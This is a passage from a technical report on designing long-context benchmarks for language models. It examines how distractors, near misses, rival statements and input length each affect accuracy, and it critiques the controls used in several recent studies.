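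log-odds = 17.34 − 0.39d − 5.11 log₁₀N − 7.04ρ + 5.62ρ²

with ρ written as a fraction. The squared term lets the curve bend into a U. The coefficient on length means that every doubling of N lowers the log-odds by about 1.5, which divides the odds of success by nearly 5.

The 50% length threshold is the number of statements at which the equation gives log-odds of 0, with the other settings at their averages over the grid, d = 5.2 and ρ = 0.5. The terms other than length then add up to

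17.34 − 2.03 − 3.52 + 1.41 = 13.20

The length term has to cancel this, so log₁₀N = 13.20 / 5.11 = 2.583, and N is about 383 statements. The same calculation gives 357 statements for o3, 153 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 105 for DeepSeek-R1 and 54 for Qwen3-32B.

The longest puzzle in the grid has 250 statements, so GPT-5's figure of 383 is an extrapolation. The equation does well within the grid, predicting 72% for GPT-5 at 250 statements, where the actual score was 76%. But at 383 statements GPT-5 would have had even less room to reason per statement under the same cap, which it had already exceeded on 32 of its 350 puzzles at 250 statements. The data support little more than a figure somewhere above 250. Gemini's 153 mostly reflects the point at which its reasoning no longer fitted under the cap.

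### Keeping the number of updates fixed

Comparing certain settings in the grid separates the effect of more distraction from that of a longer chain. Puzzles of 50 statements with 50% needles, 100 with 25%, and 250 with 10% all have 25 updates, so the chain stays about the same length while the hay grows from 25 statements to 225.

The table shows what the fitted equations predict for two models at these settings, with d at its average. The last row adds a puzzle of 250 statements with 50% needles.

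| Statements | Needle share | Updates | Hay | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 99% | 53% |
| 100 | 25% | 25 | 75 | 98% | 40% |
| 250 | 10% | 25 | 225 | 92% | 24% |
| 250 | 50% | 125 | 125 | 72% | 14% |

Adding 200 hay statements lowers GPT-5's score by about 7 points, and turning 100 of those statements into needles lowers it by another 20. Most of GPT-5's apparent length effect therefore comes from having more updates to carry out. The extra hay alone brings Qwen3-32B's score most of the way down to chance.

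These are predictions from smooth curves, and the equation can predict accuracy below the guessing rate, so the Qwen figures are the less reliable half of the table. The measured accuracies in these cells would settle the question, though for GPT-5 each comes from only 50 puzzles. Hugging Face hosts the puzzles with the number of needles recorded for each, so a designer can run the comparison on a current model.

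Another approach is to leave the target problem unchanged and add material around it, as Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) did in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. Each prompt in their benchmark, CogLoadBench, contains one target problem and similar ones to ignore, and larger versions of a prompt keep all the distractors from smaller ones. They tested five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. On word problems and chains of linked entities, accuracy held up fairly well as distractors increased moderately. It fell faster on analogy puzzles, where every distractor suggests another possible rule. The target problem stays the same length, but adding distractors lengthens the prompt, so the design does not fully separate the effect of distractors from that of length.

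Another test by Gupta and colleagues may help explain why CogniLoad gets so hard within a few thousand tokens. When they replaced a fact stated outright in the chain of linked entities with one the model had to infer, accuracy fell from 91% to 54%, although the answer was the same. In CogniLoad, the model has to make this sort of inference at every statement, working out from a description whether the queried person fits it.

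### What difficulty changes, and how the settings combine

The difficulty setting changes even more things at once than the needle share does. Going from d = 1 to d = 10 raises the number of people from 2 to 10, the number of attributes per person from 1 to 10, and the average number of conditions and changes in a statement from 2 to 11. The longer statements make the input several times longer in tokens, and the higher setting also makes a lucky guess less likely. A drop in accuracy at high d could come from any of these. Gemini 2.5 Pro overflowed on 10 of 280 puzzles at d = 1 and on 88 at d = 10, so the extra text and reasoning account for much of its drop.

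The *CogniLoad* poster at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports that in 17 of the 22 models, difficulty and length together reduced accuracy by more than their separate effects would predict. Distractors also reduced accuracy more when difficulty was higher. GPT-5 and o3 showed no detectable interactions among length, distractors and difficulty, which the designers take as a sign that these models handle the three demands almost separately.

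The GPT-5 result may only reflect how few puzzles the model failed. It got 105 of its 1,400 puzzles wrong, and 84 of those had 250 statements. At shorter lengths it was close to perfect at almost any difficulty, which leaves very little data for detecting how difficulty and length combine.

In some of the other models, the output cap may have produced the interaction. A reply overflows only when a puzzle has many statements and each takes a lot of text to work through. Phi-4-reasoning-plus overflowed on 12 of its 3,500 puzzles with 20 statements and on 1,825 of those with 250. Qwen3-32B overflowed on only one puzzle at the longest setting, so the cap can't be responsible for an interaction in that model. Rerunning the grid with a cap that grows with the input would show how many of the 17 remain.

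## Writing distractors that a model cannot discard at a glance

CogniLoad generates its distractor lines from the same templates as its relevant lines, so a model has to check a line before it can ignore it. The original needle-in-a-haystack test was much easier. Kamradt's planted sentence, about a sandwich in Dolores Park, differed in topic, style and vocabulary from the startup essays around it, so a reader could have picked it out without seeing the question.

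LongBioBench, the benchmark in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, hides its evidence among similar text. The input is a series of biographies of invented people, which all use the same sentence patterns to give a birth date, birthplace, hobby, university, subject and city of work. An input of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,250 biographies, so a model asked for one person's hobby has to distinguish it from more than a thousand other people's hobbies. Harder versions reword the sentences, or use the first person so that each name appears only once.

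The designers also placed the target biographies among Paul Graham's essays, to see how much easier the usual haystack makes the task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M scored 7.9% lower among biographies than among essays on the simplest retrieval task, and the gap grew to 28.3% and then 88.9% as the question asked for more facts. The designers conclude that a needle that doesn't fit its surroundings gives the model a shortcut. But the essays also contain no other biographies, so a model asked about ten people can copy from the only ten in the input, and the gap reflects this as well as the difference in style.

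Hong and colleagues tested the effect of the text's flow alone by comparing haystacks of intact documents with haystacks whose sentences they had shuffled at random. All 18 models did better with the shuffled text, the opposite of what we would expect if a needle stood out because it interrupts an argument. Essays are probably easy haystacks mainly because they lack content that competes with the needle.

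LongBioBench also argues against using numbers as needles, which RULER does. Several of the models it tested retrieved birth dates more accurately than hobbies or universities. Some did better at subtracting two people's ages than at reporting two facts, although the subtraction requires finding both ages first. A test whose needles are all numbers may therefore overstate how well a model finds other kinds of information.

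### A ladder of surrounding text

Suppose the question is "Which room did the porters last move crate 14 to?" and the evidence is "On 3 May the porters moved crate 14 to the east loft." The table lists five kinds of text that could surround this sentence, each sharing more with it than the one before.

| Kind of text | Example line | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | The ferry office opens at seven and closes after the last boat. | The topic |
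| Same format | On 2 May the teachers moved class 6 to the music room. | The word "class" |
| Same topic | On 2 May the porters moved crate 30 to the boiler room. | The crate number |
| Near miss | On 4 May the porters measured crate 14 for the cold store but left it where it was. | The end of the sentence |
| Rival statement | On 1 May the porters moved crate 14 to the cold store. | A comparison with the evidence |

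The first line is neutral filler and the other four are distractors. A search for "crate 14" eliminates the first three lines but returns the near miss, which the model has to read to the end. In a test that asks for a fault, a near miss is a passage that looks faulty but is correct. The model can't reject the rival statement by reading it alone, because it doesn't mention that the porters moved the crate again two days later.

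The order reflects how much work it takes to rule a line out, but measured difficulty doesn't always follow it. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* uses questions such as which castle belongs to Stannis Baratheon, a fantasy character. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the distractors were about his relatives, who share his surname. When the distractors gave the castles of unrelated characters, which the table would count as same topic, it got 4 of 36 questions wrong (89% correct). With so few errors, the reversal may be due to chance. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) was designed to have three levels of distractor, but facts about easily confused names turned out to be as hard as facts of the same type about clearly different names. A designer should measure the difficulty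 of the levels before relying on them.

The number of lines at each level matters too. In LongBioBench's density test, the generator sets the probability that other people's biographies include the attribute in the question. For a question about hobbies, a biography that mentions a hobby is a same-topic distractor, and one that doesn't is only same-format text. Higher density hurt performance more on subtracting ages than on looking up a fact in a first-person biography. The test covered only one small model, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

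### Removing the words that question and evidence share

Search works on the crate question because "crate 14" appears in both the question and the evidence. Most long-context tests have this overlap. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) measured the share of a question's words that also appear in the text that answers it. The share was about 90% for the original needle test, 57% for a RULER retrieval task and 55% for BABILong.

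NoLiMa reduces the word overlap between question and needle to 7%, with needles that a model can connect to the question only through something it already knows. One needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks about the state of Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony.

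Twelve models from 2024 did well on short texts, but at 32,000 tokens ten of them scored at most half as high. The table shows Llama 3.3 70B's results at that length.

| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Repeats the needle's own keyword | 98.5% |
| Needs one association | 56.2% |
| Needs one association, with four names to choose from | 93.1% |
| Needs two associations | 25.9% |
| Needs two associations, with four names to choose from | 87.2% |

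The multiple-choice questions require the same associations as the open ones, so the model could evidently make those associations. The four names let it search only the few passages where they occur. Guessing would score 25%, which is far too low to explain the improvement.

Modarressi and colleagues then added a distractor, one irrelevant sentence that contained the question's keyword. They define a model's effective length as the longest input at which it keeps 85% of its short-text score. The extra sentence cut GPT-4o's effective length from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

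Hong and colleagues point out that 72.4% of these question-needle pairs require outside knowledge, so a wrong answer may mean that the model didn't know, for example, where a museum is. They wrote needles that need no such knowledge and varied how closely their meaning matched the question. Models handled the looser matches in short inputs, but as the input grew, their accuracy fell faster on these than on closer matches, which supports Modarressi and colleagues' main finding.

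### Near misses and hard negatives

Hong and colleagues also ran the clearest small experiment on near misses. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits when models do badly on long inputs, but the researchers have published their code and test sentences, so anyone can rerun the experiment.

The question asks for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the needle says that it was to write every week. Four distractors each change one detail:

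- The advice came from a college professor.
- It was the worst advice the classmate gave.
- The classmate was from high school.
- The narrator used to think it was the best advice, but no longer does.

The first three are near misses. The fourth is a rival statement, which its own last words withdraw.

One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with input length. When the haystack consisted of research papers, the high-school distractor lowered accuracy the most. It closely matches the question, and the difference appears only in its last clause. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would hide this difference.

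*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on 2,766 questions from eleven existing datasets, adding random documents, random chat histories or "hard negatives", which are passages that look relevant but don't help. The reported drop of up to 80% is misleading because it comes from the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is based on a harmonic mean, an average that one very low score can pull down. That model scored 0.8% on one of the eleven datasets. Its ordinary average still fell substantially, from 48% to 27%.

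The results on single datasets are more informative. The table gives accuracy on MultihopRAG, whose questions require combining several documents.

| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 81% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 74% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70% | 41% | 63% |

Hard negatives sharply lowered Gemini's score and barely affected gpt-oss-120b, while DeepSeek-R1 did worst with random documents. A designer who tuned distractors against one of these models would have misjudged their effect on the other two. On competition mathematics, hard negatives lowered Gemini's score by less than five points, probably because those problems contain everything needed to solve them and the model could ignore the surrounding text.

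Lee and colleagues also found that the more similar a distractor was to the question, the more reasoning the models wrote and the less accurate they were. They pooled all three kinds of distractor when grouping them by similarity, so this pattern may partly reflect differences between the kinds.

### Logic Haystacks

The more a distractor resembles the evidence, the more likely it is to change the correct answer. *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2026) removes this risk with first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "everyone who is happy is rich". Its generator writes each sentence in simplified English together with its logical formula, so a theorem prover (a program that derives consequences from formulas) can check the whole text.

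The model gets a numbered list of sentences and a hypothesis, and has to name the lines that together contradict the hypothesis. In Sileo's small example, the hypothesis is that Mary is not rich. The three lines are that everyone who is happy is rich, that Mary is happy, and that Nina is rich. The first two together contradict the hypothesis, and the third is a distractor.

Thousands of random sentences about a limited set of people soon contradict one another. A text that contradicts itself is useless here, because in classical logic it contradicts every hypothesis. Sileo's method works as follows:

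1. Generate many consistent blocks of 32 sentences.
2. Join two blocks and ask the prover whether the result contradicts itself.
3. If it does, use the prover's proof to identify the sentences responsible, delete one at random and check again until the text is consistent.
4. Join the merged blocks in the same way, roughly doubling the length each time, up to 4,096 sentences.
5. Add a hypothesis that the text contradicts, and let the prover list the sentences in its proof.
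6. Remove each of those sentences in turn and rerun the prover. Keep the item only if the contradiction disappears every time.

The last step makes the answer unique, because if removing a sentence ends the contradiction, every proof must use that sentence and no distractor can replace it. Sileo makes shorter versions by deleting distractors, which is safe because removing statements from a consistent text can't make it inconsistent. The evidence and the depth of the reasoning therefore stay the same as the text grows from 8 sentences to 2,048 (about 25,000 tokens).

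Sileo tested models from 2024 that could all find an ordinary needle almost perfectly in at least 32,000 tokens. With generated distractors, their performance was already collapsing at 128 sentences, or about 1,600 tokens. When the answer required two lines of evidence, no model scored above 20% at 1,024 sentences. Scores were higher when sentences from Graham's essays replaced the generated distractors, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's large advantage over the other models on the harder version did not show up.

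Many wrong answers shared only a name with the hypothesis. When asked what contradicts the claim that Marvin is a formal European, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose a line about Michelle and Marvin hating each other. The correct answer was the line stating that Marvin is not formal.

Sileo also made a version of the task that hides the hypothesis in the text and asks which lines contradict each other. This was hard even when the other lines were essay sentences, because the model was no longer given a claim to check the lines against.

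These scores probably understate what a current model can do. The models were prompted to answer without explanation, and none was a reasoning model. Sileo reports that written reasoning made no drastic difference in early trials, but he tried it on these older models. The construction doesn't depend on any model and is still useful, though generating the data took 12 days on 52 processor threads.

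### Proving that a distractor leaves the answer unchanged

A simpler puzzle needs only a few lines of code in place of a theorem prover. The designer stores every line as a record, writes the English from the record, and then makes these checks:

1. Write a solver that returns every answer the records support, since one that stops at the first answer can't detect a second.
2. Run it on the evidence alone. It should return the intended answer.
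3. Add the distractors and run it again. It should return the same single answer.
4. Delete each line of evidence in turn, keeping the distractors. The solver should never return the intended answer.

In the crate puzzle at the start of this report, crate 14 is in the same room as crate 9, crate 9 is with crate 22, and crate 22 is in the east loft. This solver collects all the crates that must be together and returns every room that any of them is in:

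```
def rooms(crate, links, places):
    group = {crate}
    while True:
        bigger = (group
                  | {b for a, b in links if a in group}
                  | {a for a, b in links if b in group})
        if bigger == group:
            return {room for c, room in places if c in group}
        group = bigger
```

The table shows what it returns for three pairs of distractors.

| Distractors | Full text | Without "crate 9 is with crate 22" |
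|---|---|---|
| Crate 41 is with crate 6. Crate 6 is in the cold store. | East loft | Nothing |
| Crate 30 is with crate 14. Crate 30 is in the cold store. | East loft and cold store | Cold store |
| Crate 30 is with crate 14. Crate 30 is in the east loft. | East loft | East loft |

The second pair creates a second correct answer. Each line is harmless by itself, but together they imply that crate 14 is in the cold store, and a model that gives this answer would be marked wrong despite sound reasoning. The third pair is harder to notice because the original answer is still right. It lets the model reach that answer from two lines instead of the three the designer intended, and only the deletion check catches this.

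A generator can avoid both faults if it never states a room for a crate it has attached to the evidence. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) does the equivalent for arithmetic problems, using one-way dependencies like those in GSM-Infinite.

A rival statement also needs a rule for deciding which statement is correct, such as a date or an instruction that later entries replace earlier ones. An experiment in the appendix of *Context Poisoning* seems to lack one. It asks a small model, Gemma-3-4B, for a secret code and adds decoys worded identically to the evidence except for the number. Accuracy fell from 100% with no decoys to 67% with one, 33% with two and 7% with five. The paper attributes the drop to confusable text. But if nothing distinguishes the true code, guessing would score 50%, 33% and 17%, which is close to the model's results over 15 trials per setting.

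No solver can check ordinary prose for accidental answers, so designers who use it have to search for them. Modarressi and colleagues had a model read their books in pieces of about 250 tokens and try to answer every question from each piece. A person reviewed whatever it flagged, and they repeated the process until they found nothing more to remove. To measure how much the filter might miss, they also planted the real needles in random pieces, and the model found 99.8% of them.

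*The First Drop of Ink* uses a weaker filter, in which a model discards any distractor that contains the correct answer. This filter does not remove passages that support a different valid answer.

Human review still finds problems after automatic checks. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark on conflicts between a model's memory and the output of its tools, first used programs to confirm that each distractor differed from the correct answer and from other values that Wikidata, a public database, lists as valid. Two people then read all 575 records, repaired 39 distractors and removed 33 records.

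## Separating the effect of length from the effect of distractors

Adding fifty distractors to a puzzle both lengthens the input and introduces lines that compete with the evidence. If a model then gets the puzzle wrong, either change could be the cause, even when a solver has proved that the answer is still the same. Two papers reach opposite conclusions about the cause. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, conclude that length is harmful by itself. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, concludes that length does almost no harm when a model only has to look something up.

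### Models that recite the evidence and still fail

Du and colleagues split short problems into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of Graham's essays in between. The problems came from MMLU (exam questions with four answer options), GSM8K (school arithmetic), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and an invented task that lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.

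In a separate run, two small open models had to recite the evidence and the question, and only exact copies counted. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B correctly recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, the same number as with no essays. But its accuracy on the problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. The 30 failed recitations could explain at most 3 points of that 24-point drop.

"Perfect retrieval" describes only some of the results. On the variable sums, Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, but its recitation score also fell, from 100% to 83%. On MMLU, Mistral 7B's recitation score dropped by 29 points at 30,000 tokens.

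The recitation check also can't show whether the model used the evidence when answering, because it recites in one run and answers in another. The recitation prompt tells it to copy the problem out, while the MMLU prompt ends with "The correct option is", which calls for an immediate answer. A model that can find the evidence when told to copy it may not use it properly when answering. The remedy that Du and colleagues propose fits this explanation. They had the model copy out the evidence and then answer from the copy in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

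### Essays, blank space and masked tokens

Even irrelevant essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues tried less distracting fillers. One was whitespace. Another was masked filler, which the model cannot attend to but whose tokens still count toward position. The model then sees only the evidence and the question, 30,000 positions apart. In another version, they put the whitespace first and the evidence right beside the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each.

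| Task | Score without filler | Essays | Whitespace | Masked | Whitespace first, evidence beside question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 96% | 85 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 88% | 12 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| MMLU | 63% | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| HumanEval | 57% | 48 | 32 | 50 | 18 |

The scores without filler varied by up to about two points between versions, and each experiment ran only once. On MMLU, scores dropped by about the same amount regardless of the type of filler or the position of the evidence, as expected if only length mattered. On variable sums and HumanEval, moving the evidence next to the question recovered a good part of the drop, so the distance between them also matters there.

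Larger commercial models coped much better. The next table gives their accuracy without filler and with 30,000 tokens of whitespace between evidence and question.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 100% → 100% | (see below) | 100% → 100% |
| GSM8K | 87.8% → 80.8% | 95.3% → 89.3% | 83.2% → 89.4% |
| MMLU | 82.4% → 81.4% | 82.2% → 14.6% | 81.9% → 78.0% |
| HumanEval | 68.3% → 65.2% | 90.2% → 85.4% | 86.0% → 84.2% |

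The published table gives Claude the same scores on variable sums as on HumanEval at every length. These scores almost certainly belong to HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Solving 148 of them gives 90.2%, and the scores at the longer lengths also correspond to whole numbers of problems. Every other variable-sum score in the paper is a whole percentage, consistent with a set of 100 problems, which could not produce 90.2%. The model is also listed as Claude 3.5 in the table but as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text.

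Claude's MMLU score of 14.6% also calls for caution. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the score suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. Without Claude's results, the evidence that length hurts these models is weak. On arithmetic, GPT-4o lost seven points and Gemini gained six. On HumanEval, GPT-4o solved five fewer problems and Gemini three fewer. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation check on the commercial models because these sometimes refused to recite.

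### Fixing the length and changing the surroundings

Liu hides one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in a long input and asks for the river's code. For each trial, Liu builds four versions with the same evidence and question:

- The short version contains nothing else.
- The neutral version adds random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
- The competing version fills the same space with statements such as "The secret code of the garden is 7350", choosing each noun at random from a list of 51.
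- The masked version hides the filler from the model but keeps the position count.

The three long versions have the same length and the evidence in the same place, so any difference between them comes from the surroundings.

With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but with competing statements it was 0.11 to 0.21. Three of the other four models also lost almost no accuracy with neutral filler, though Liu reports this only for inputs of up to about 4,000 tokens. The exception, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

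Liu also measures the probability the model gives the correct code and reports the loss in nats, a logarithmic unit in which a loss of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7. At 32,000 tokens, the median loss was 0.004 nats for neutral numbers and 4.76 nats for competing statements. A loss of 4.76 nats divides the probability by more than 100.

### How statements compete for attention

Language models draw on earlier text through attention. For each token it processes, the model scores all the earlier tokens for relevance and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share that goes to the evidence is

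a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

where s* is the evidence's score and s_j are the scores of everything else. This conversion is called softmax. Dividing top and bottom by e^(s*) gives a more convenient form:

a* = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−(s* − s_j)))

Only the gap between the evidence's score and each competitor's score matters, and a competitor's weight shrinks exponentially as the gap widens.

*The First Drop of Ink* measured these gaps in Llama 3.1 8B, in the small set of attention heads that retrieve information from the input. Repeated filler sentences scored 7 to 10 below the evidence, and hard distractors only 2 to 3 below. If the gaps are 8 and 2.5 and all passages are the same length, each filler passage adds about 0.0003 to the sum and each hard distractor adds about 0.08, or about 245 times as much.

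| Other passages | Evidence's share of attention |
|---|---|
| 1,000 filler | 75% |
| 2,000 filler | 60% |
| 990 filler, 10 hard distractors | 46% |
| 900 filler, 100 hard distractors | 11% |
| 1,000 hard distractors | 1% |

Replacing ten filler passages with distractors takes more attention away from the evidence than adding another thousand filler passages. The first 100 distractors cause nearly all of the loss in attention, which matches the steep early fall in accuracy that *The First Drop of Ink* reports.

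By this formula, adding length always reduces the evidence's share slightly, since even filler takes some. Liu offers a possible explanation for why the added length did no harm in practice. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. With the gaps above, reaching 0.35 would take about 5,500 filler passages or 23 hard distractors. Those gaps come from a different model, so these numbers are only illustrative.

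Across 126,473 trials on five models with inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens, the log of the evidence's share of attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. The comparison somewhat favours attention, because length varied only fourfold while the number of contradictory statements ranged from none to six or more. In inputs without contradictions, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

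The measurements also don't show that lost attention causes the errors, as Liu acknowledges. *The First Drop of Ink* intervened by rescaling Llama's attention scores so that the highest-scoring tokens received a larger share of attention, but accuracy fell at every proportion of distractors. The paper attributes this to the model having learned to work with the original scaling. That is plausible, but the causal claim still lacks experimental support.

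### Why masking is a poor control for length

In Liu's retrieval task, masking the neutral filler lowered the model's scores. At 32,000 tokens, the model scored 0.96 to 0.99 with the filler visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with it masked. For the random numbers, masking lowered the score by 46 points.

If masking removed a distraction, it should have helped or made no difference. Liu's explanation is that masking creates an input unlike anything in training, with two pieces of text 30,000 positions apart and nothing between them. Most current open models encode position by rotating the vectors used to compute attention scores, so that the scores depend partly on the distance between tokens. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope* (2026) analyses how this method fails as inputs grow. For example, a shift of one token may change the score too little for the model to distinguish neighbouring positions. Such a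 failure would be a real problem with long inputs, but a masked gap may well exaggerate it.

Whitespace filler has a similar problem. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU questions with and without about 4,000 tokens of filler. The model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with the same text masked and 36.0% with whitespace. Thousands of consecutive spaces are evidently not neutral to the model, so a drop under whitespace can't be attributed to length alone.

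These results weaken the evidence from two of the conditions that Du and colleagues tested. Liu calls the masked condition the only remaining evidence for a pure length effect, but that overlooks Graham's essays, which are visible, ordinary prose unrelated to the exam questions. Llama lost 21 points on MMLU with only 7,500 tokens of them. Liu's test of visible text on MMLU stops at about 4,000 tokens and covers one model, so it can't rule out a loss at greater lengths.

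### Rival statements without a right answer

A more serious flaw is that about one competing statement in 51 also concerns the river but gives it a different code, because Liu draws the nouns at random. These are rival statements, the highest level in the ranking of surrounding text, and Liu describes no rule for deciding which code is correct. A 2,048-token input contains about three of them on average, and a 32,000-token input about 50.

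The ambiguity made about half of Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss unavoidable. A reader who can't tell the true code from one rival would give each a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats, while the model's loss was 1.37. With three rivals, the reader's loss would be 1.39 nats and the model's was 2.48. In both cases the model did worse than it would have by guessing evenly among the codes.

When the input contained no rival, Liu's models had an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00 at lengths of up to 2,048 tokens, even though other statements in the same format filled the rest of the input. At those lengths, the experiment shows that contradictions are harmful and that merely similar statements are nearly harmless. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival, so the experiment can't show whether similar statements do more damage in longer inputs. Excluding the river from the random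 draw would have made it possible to test this.

### Removing one kind of passage at a time

Experiments with real passages suggest that both length and distractors matter. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models a question with 20 short passages, one of which held the answer. In one version, the other 19 were the passages a search engine ranked highest for the question. The second version replaced 15 of these with low-ranked passages from the same collection, which hardly changed the total length.

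Phi-2 answered 52.5% of questions exactly right with the answer passage alone, 24.5% with the 19 strong competitors added, and 30.5% after the swap. The six-point gain must come from weaker competition. Most of the loss remained, though, and the four strong competitors still in the input may be responsible. A third version with no strong competitors would have shown how much of the remaining loss was due to length. The gain for the other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, disappeared on this measure when the passages were longer.

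*The First Drop of Ink* includes a comparison that isolates length better. The experiment started with about 131,000 tokens, of which 20% were hard distractors and 80% random Wikipedia passages, and removed only random passages until 27,000 tokens remained. Accuracy improved even though the amount of hard distractors stayed at about 26,000 tokens. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved as much as in a parallel run that started with 80% hard distractors and removed only those. Random text therefore lowered accuracy for these 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, at least when the input already contained distractors.

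*Distractor-Aware Truncation* applies the same idea to newer models. It shortens BABILong inputs of up to 32,000 tokens to a quarter of their length by cutting only the book text and keeping every fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 20% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 33% to 43%, while Claude Opus 4.7 (73% both times) and GPT-5.5 (93% and 95%) hardly changed. The usual shortcut of cutting out the middle of the input lowered GPT-5.5's score from 92% to 31%. This happened because all the facts survived in fewer than 1% of the samples, so shortening inputs this way measures how often the cut removes the answer.

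### More items to process

Length can also be confounded with the amount of work a task requires. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 2 and 2,000 small items and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model had classified correctly when shown alone. All the models did worse as the number of items grew, and none got more than 20% of the totals right at 2,000 items.

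Chen and colleagues then padded each item with irrelevant sentences, which raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates barely changed. Success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and at −0.37 with total length, but the correlation with length nearly disappeared among inputs with the same number of items.

Every item in this task is evidence, so the study separates the effect of length from the effect of the amount of evidence and does not address distractors. Some of the collapse also comes from small error rates adding up over many items. A model that classifies 99.9% of items correctly would get all of 1,000 items right only 37% of the time, although its total could still be correct if opposite mistakes cancelled out. Replies were also capped at 20,000 tokens, which leaves ten tokens per item when there are 2,000 items. The padding was unusually easy to skip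 because it came between labels announcing irrelevant text, and the cheaper models that took this test were not the strongest of the 16.

### Long inputs that shorten the reasoning

The best evidence for a length effect in recent models comes from a task that requires no search. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before a self-contained mathematics problem. The table gives accuracy on 400 olympiad-level problems and the average number of reasoning tokens.

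| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

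With 400 problems, Gemini's drop could be due to chance, but gpt-oss-120b's is too large for that. Rodionov and colleagues also tested two models with mathematical lemmas instead of the plays and got almost the same results, so the subject of the extra text seems to matter little.

The models shortened their reasoning mostly by checking their answers less. On a set of easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after about 800 tokens with the problem alone and 700 with the extra text, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter with the extra text. Rodionov and colleagues also cut the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning and had the model continue from there. Given identical reasoning up to the cut, the model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with the problem alone and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of extra text.

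Shorter reasoning does not fully explain the loss in accuracy. Appending an instruction to check everything again raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays in the input, and to 71.8% without them. A small model that Rodionov and colleagues trained to keep reasoning at full length still scored slightly lower after irrelevant text.

These drops under visible, irrelevant prose show that Liu's result does not extend to hard reasoning, which Liu allows for. With a long input, a model can look up a code with almost no loss of accuracy and still solve an olympiad problem less carefully.

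### Which controls to run

Length and distractors can also act together, so a designer needs at least four versions of every item: short and long, each with and without distractors. Suppose a model scores as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | No distractors | 40 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 96% | 90% |
| Long | 92% | 70% |

Length alone lowers the score by 4 points and distractors alone lower it by 6, but together they lower it by 26. The remaining 16 points come from the interaction between the two. A designer who compared only the long versions with and without distractors would attribute 22 points to distractors. Hong and colleagues saw this pattern when their near-miss distractors lowered scores more in longer inputs.

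The comparison works only if the versions differ in nothing else. The table lists the controls that the disputed experiments either used or lacked.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Give the evidence and question alone | The item is too hard at any length |
| Fill the long version with visible, ordinary text, and repeat with a second kind of text | The loss comes from something odd about the filler, as with whitespace or masking |
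| Replace filler with distractors of equal length and keep the evidence in place | The loss with distractors comes from a longer input or a new position |
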